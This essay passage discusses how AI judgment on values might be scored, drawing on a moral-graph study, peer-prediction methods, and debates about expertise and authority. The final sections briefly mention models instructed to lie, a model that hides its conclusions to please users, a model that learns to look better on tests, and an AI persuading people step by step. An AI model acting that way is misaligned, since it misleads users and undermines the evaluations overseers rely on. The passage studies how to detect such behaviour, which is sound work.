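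Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first might capture what really mattered about the second, or balance it against something else that matters.

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers used PageRank, the Google method that EigenBench's scoring resembles, to find the leading values. PageRank also counts indirect support. If people consider honesty with tact wiser than blunt honesty, and a third value wiser still, the third value gains from both judgments.

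One result suggests that a graph could bring out relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. But this is one value on one question, and it came up in only 22% of those participants' 60 conversations.

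The researchers also showed participants where their own value had ended up, and 89% thought its position was fair. Similar acceptance would help a score that laypeople needed to trust.

The stories are the weak point. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and people might have approved of the opposite change if GPT-4 had described it equally well. The arrows in the graph formed only one small loop. Having so few loops could mean that participants shared a sense of which values were wiser, or that GPT-4 kept telling its stories in the same direction. Showing half the participants each story in reverse would help distinguish these explanations. Klingefjord and colleagues agree that researchers need to find out how far a convincing story can sway people.

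They hope a superintelligent AI could one day add values and arrows of its own, which people would then check. People may well recognise a moral improvement they could not have thought of themselves. But a persuader could lead them a long way through small steps that each looked like progress.

### Letting verdicts and judges correct each other

Williams responds to the circularity he describes by arguing that knowledge of verdicts and knowledge of procedures can improve together, an idea he takes from the history of measuring temperature. People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that fluids expand as they feel hotter, and built instruments that detected changes more accurately than skin could. They then used boiling water to fix a numerical scale, found that its temperature varied, and replaced it with steam. Chemists never had a perfect thermometer or a temperature they knew for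 certain, but each improvement helped them make the next one.

Williams applies this to democracy with an imaginary example. Experts conclude that an election was reliable and that the war that followed was right. New research then shows that the original reports on the war left out important facts. If the war now looks wrong, the experts have a reason to reconsider whether the election was reliable, and if it still looks reliable, they have a reason to look at the war again. They keep revising until their judgments fit together.

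A town could rank AI judges in a similar way. It might start with verdicts that nearly everyone accepts and drop any AI that rejected them without a good reason. When a remaining AI challenged a common opinion, reviewers would examine its argument. The AI would rise in the ranking if its challenges often changed people's minds and they still agreed with the change years later. It would fall if reviewers found its arguments unsound. Unlike peer scoring, this method lets a better judge start a correction on its own if it has a good argument.

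More than one set of judgments can be internally consistent. Reviewers who began as libertarians and reviewers who began as egalitarians might reach stable rankings with different AIs at the top. A ranking would be much more convincing if both groups reached it.

Williams identifies another difficulty, which is that measuring politics can change it. If experts announce that a democracy works badly, people may stop voting carefully and make it worse, whereas publishing a temperature reading doesn't change the temperature of the water. Similarly, if a ranking of AIs were published, reviewers might start to rely on the leading AI, and their judgments would then fit its answers better.

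He also doubts that the public would trust the experts, who may have careers and institutions to protect. Williams describes one possible check, a rule from Robert Goodin and David Estlund that treats a 98% majority as suspicious because people copying one another explains it better than near-perfect competence does. The town could apply it to its reviewers.

Scoring by later approval could support a rough ranking that people kept revising, and it would be better at eliminating poor judges than at choosing between good ones. It could show that an AI judged better than people only if reviewers who disagreed at the start and did not depend on the AI still came to prefer its judgments to their own.

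### Can an AI earn trust from its record?

People already rely on columnists and other commentators whose judgment nobody has certified, so it may be unfair to demand more of an AI. On an optimistic view, an AI could gradually earn trust through different kinds of tests. Developers could score its forecasts, have it play complex strategy games, check its arguments for contradictions and factual errors, and ask it to predict what particular experts would conclude after careful thought. AI systems have improved at writing simple and elegant software, even though those qualities are hard to verify.

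This argument is convincing for questions such as which companies should replace their chief executives, because later profits will provide some evidence, but it is less convincing for values. A pollster can predict an expert's conclusions without having the expert's judgment, and a consistent argument can start from terrible premises. As the comparison with columnists shows, people manage without certification, but the columnists they trust may still have poor judgment.

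Prewitt disagrees, arguing that a measurement of value always includes the person measuring because people cannot separate themselves from what they are trying to measure. He compares this to trying to see the tops of both your shoulders at once, which you can't do because your eyes are attached to the same body. Any test of beauty also has to assume something about what beauty is. Prewitt expects AI's measured moral ability to plateau near human level as long as people keep thinking for themselves.

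His warning applies well to scores based on agreement, and the moral graph shows how easily an AI can become part of the measuring process. But he goes too far in concluding that such measurements "will never tell us anything worth taking seriously". If a model changes its verdict on a tax when someone changes the taxpayer's name, we can see that something is wrong without agreeing whether the tax is just.

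### What the scores can still do

Peer scores can help detect insincerity in AI models, as they did when weak experts identified models that researchers had told to lie. Qiu and colleagues found that combining several weak experts usually worked better than relying on the best one. On political questions, peer scores could help reveal a model that hides its conclusions to please users, but researchers have tested this method only on questions with answer keys.

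Qiu and colleagues suggest that developers also use peer scores to compare a new version of a model with its predecessor, to find out whether it has really improved or has only learned to look better. A majority vote is no use with two models, because any disagreement is a tie, but peer prediction often works with two. When they compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger ones tended to score higher. Scoring two 8-billion-parameter models on about 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours when a language model judged one model's answers directly. A higher score on political questions would be a reason to read the new version's answers, but it wouldn't prove that they were better.

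Surprisingly popular answers can draw attention to neglected views. The rule could not distinguish the opponents of debtors' prisons from the sect that condemned portraits, but it would have shown in both towns that more people held the view than most residents realised. That is a good reason to put the view on the agenda of a public meeting, where people could examine the arguments. Low approval later can also serve as a warning. If most of the original panel regret the hospital after two years, the council should find out why before taking the same AI's advice again.

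### What makes you boss?

Even proof that an AI judged better than people would not by itself give it authority. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including those who are wrong about the issue, could accept the claim to expertise. The economist Bryan Caplan replied (Cato Unbound, 2006) that knowing best is a better reason to rule than being more numerous, and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Whichever of them is correct, an AI whose score only its designers could interpret would fail Estlund's test, because reasonable people could doubt the score.
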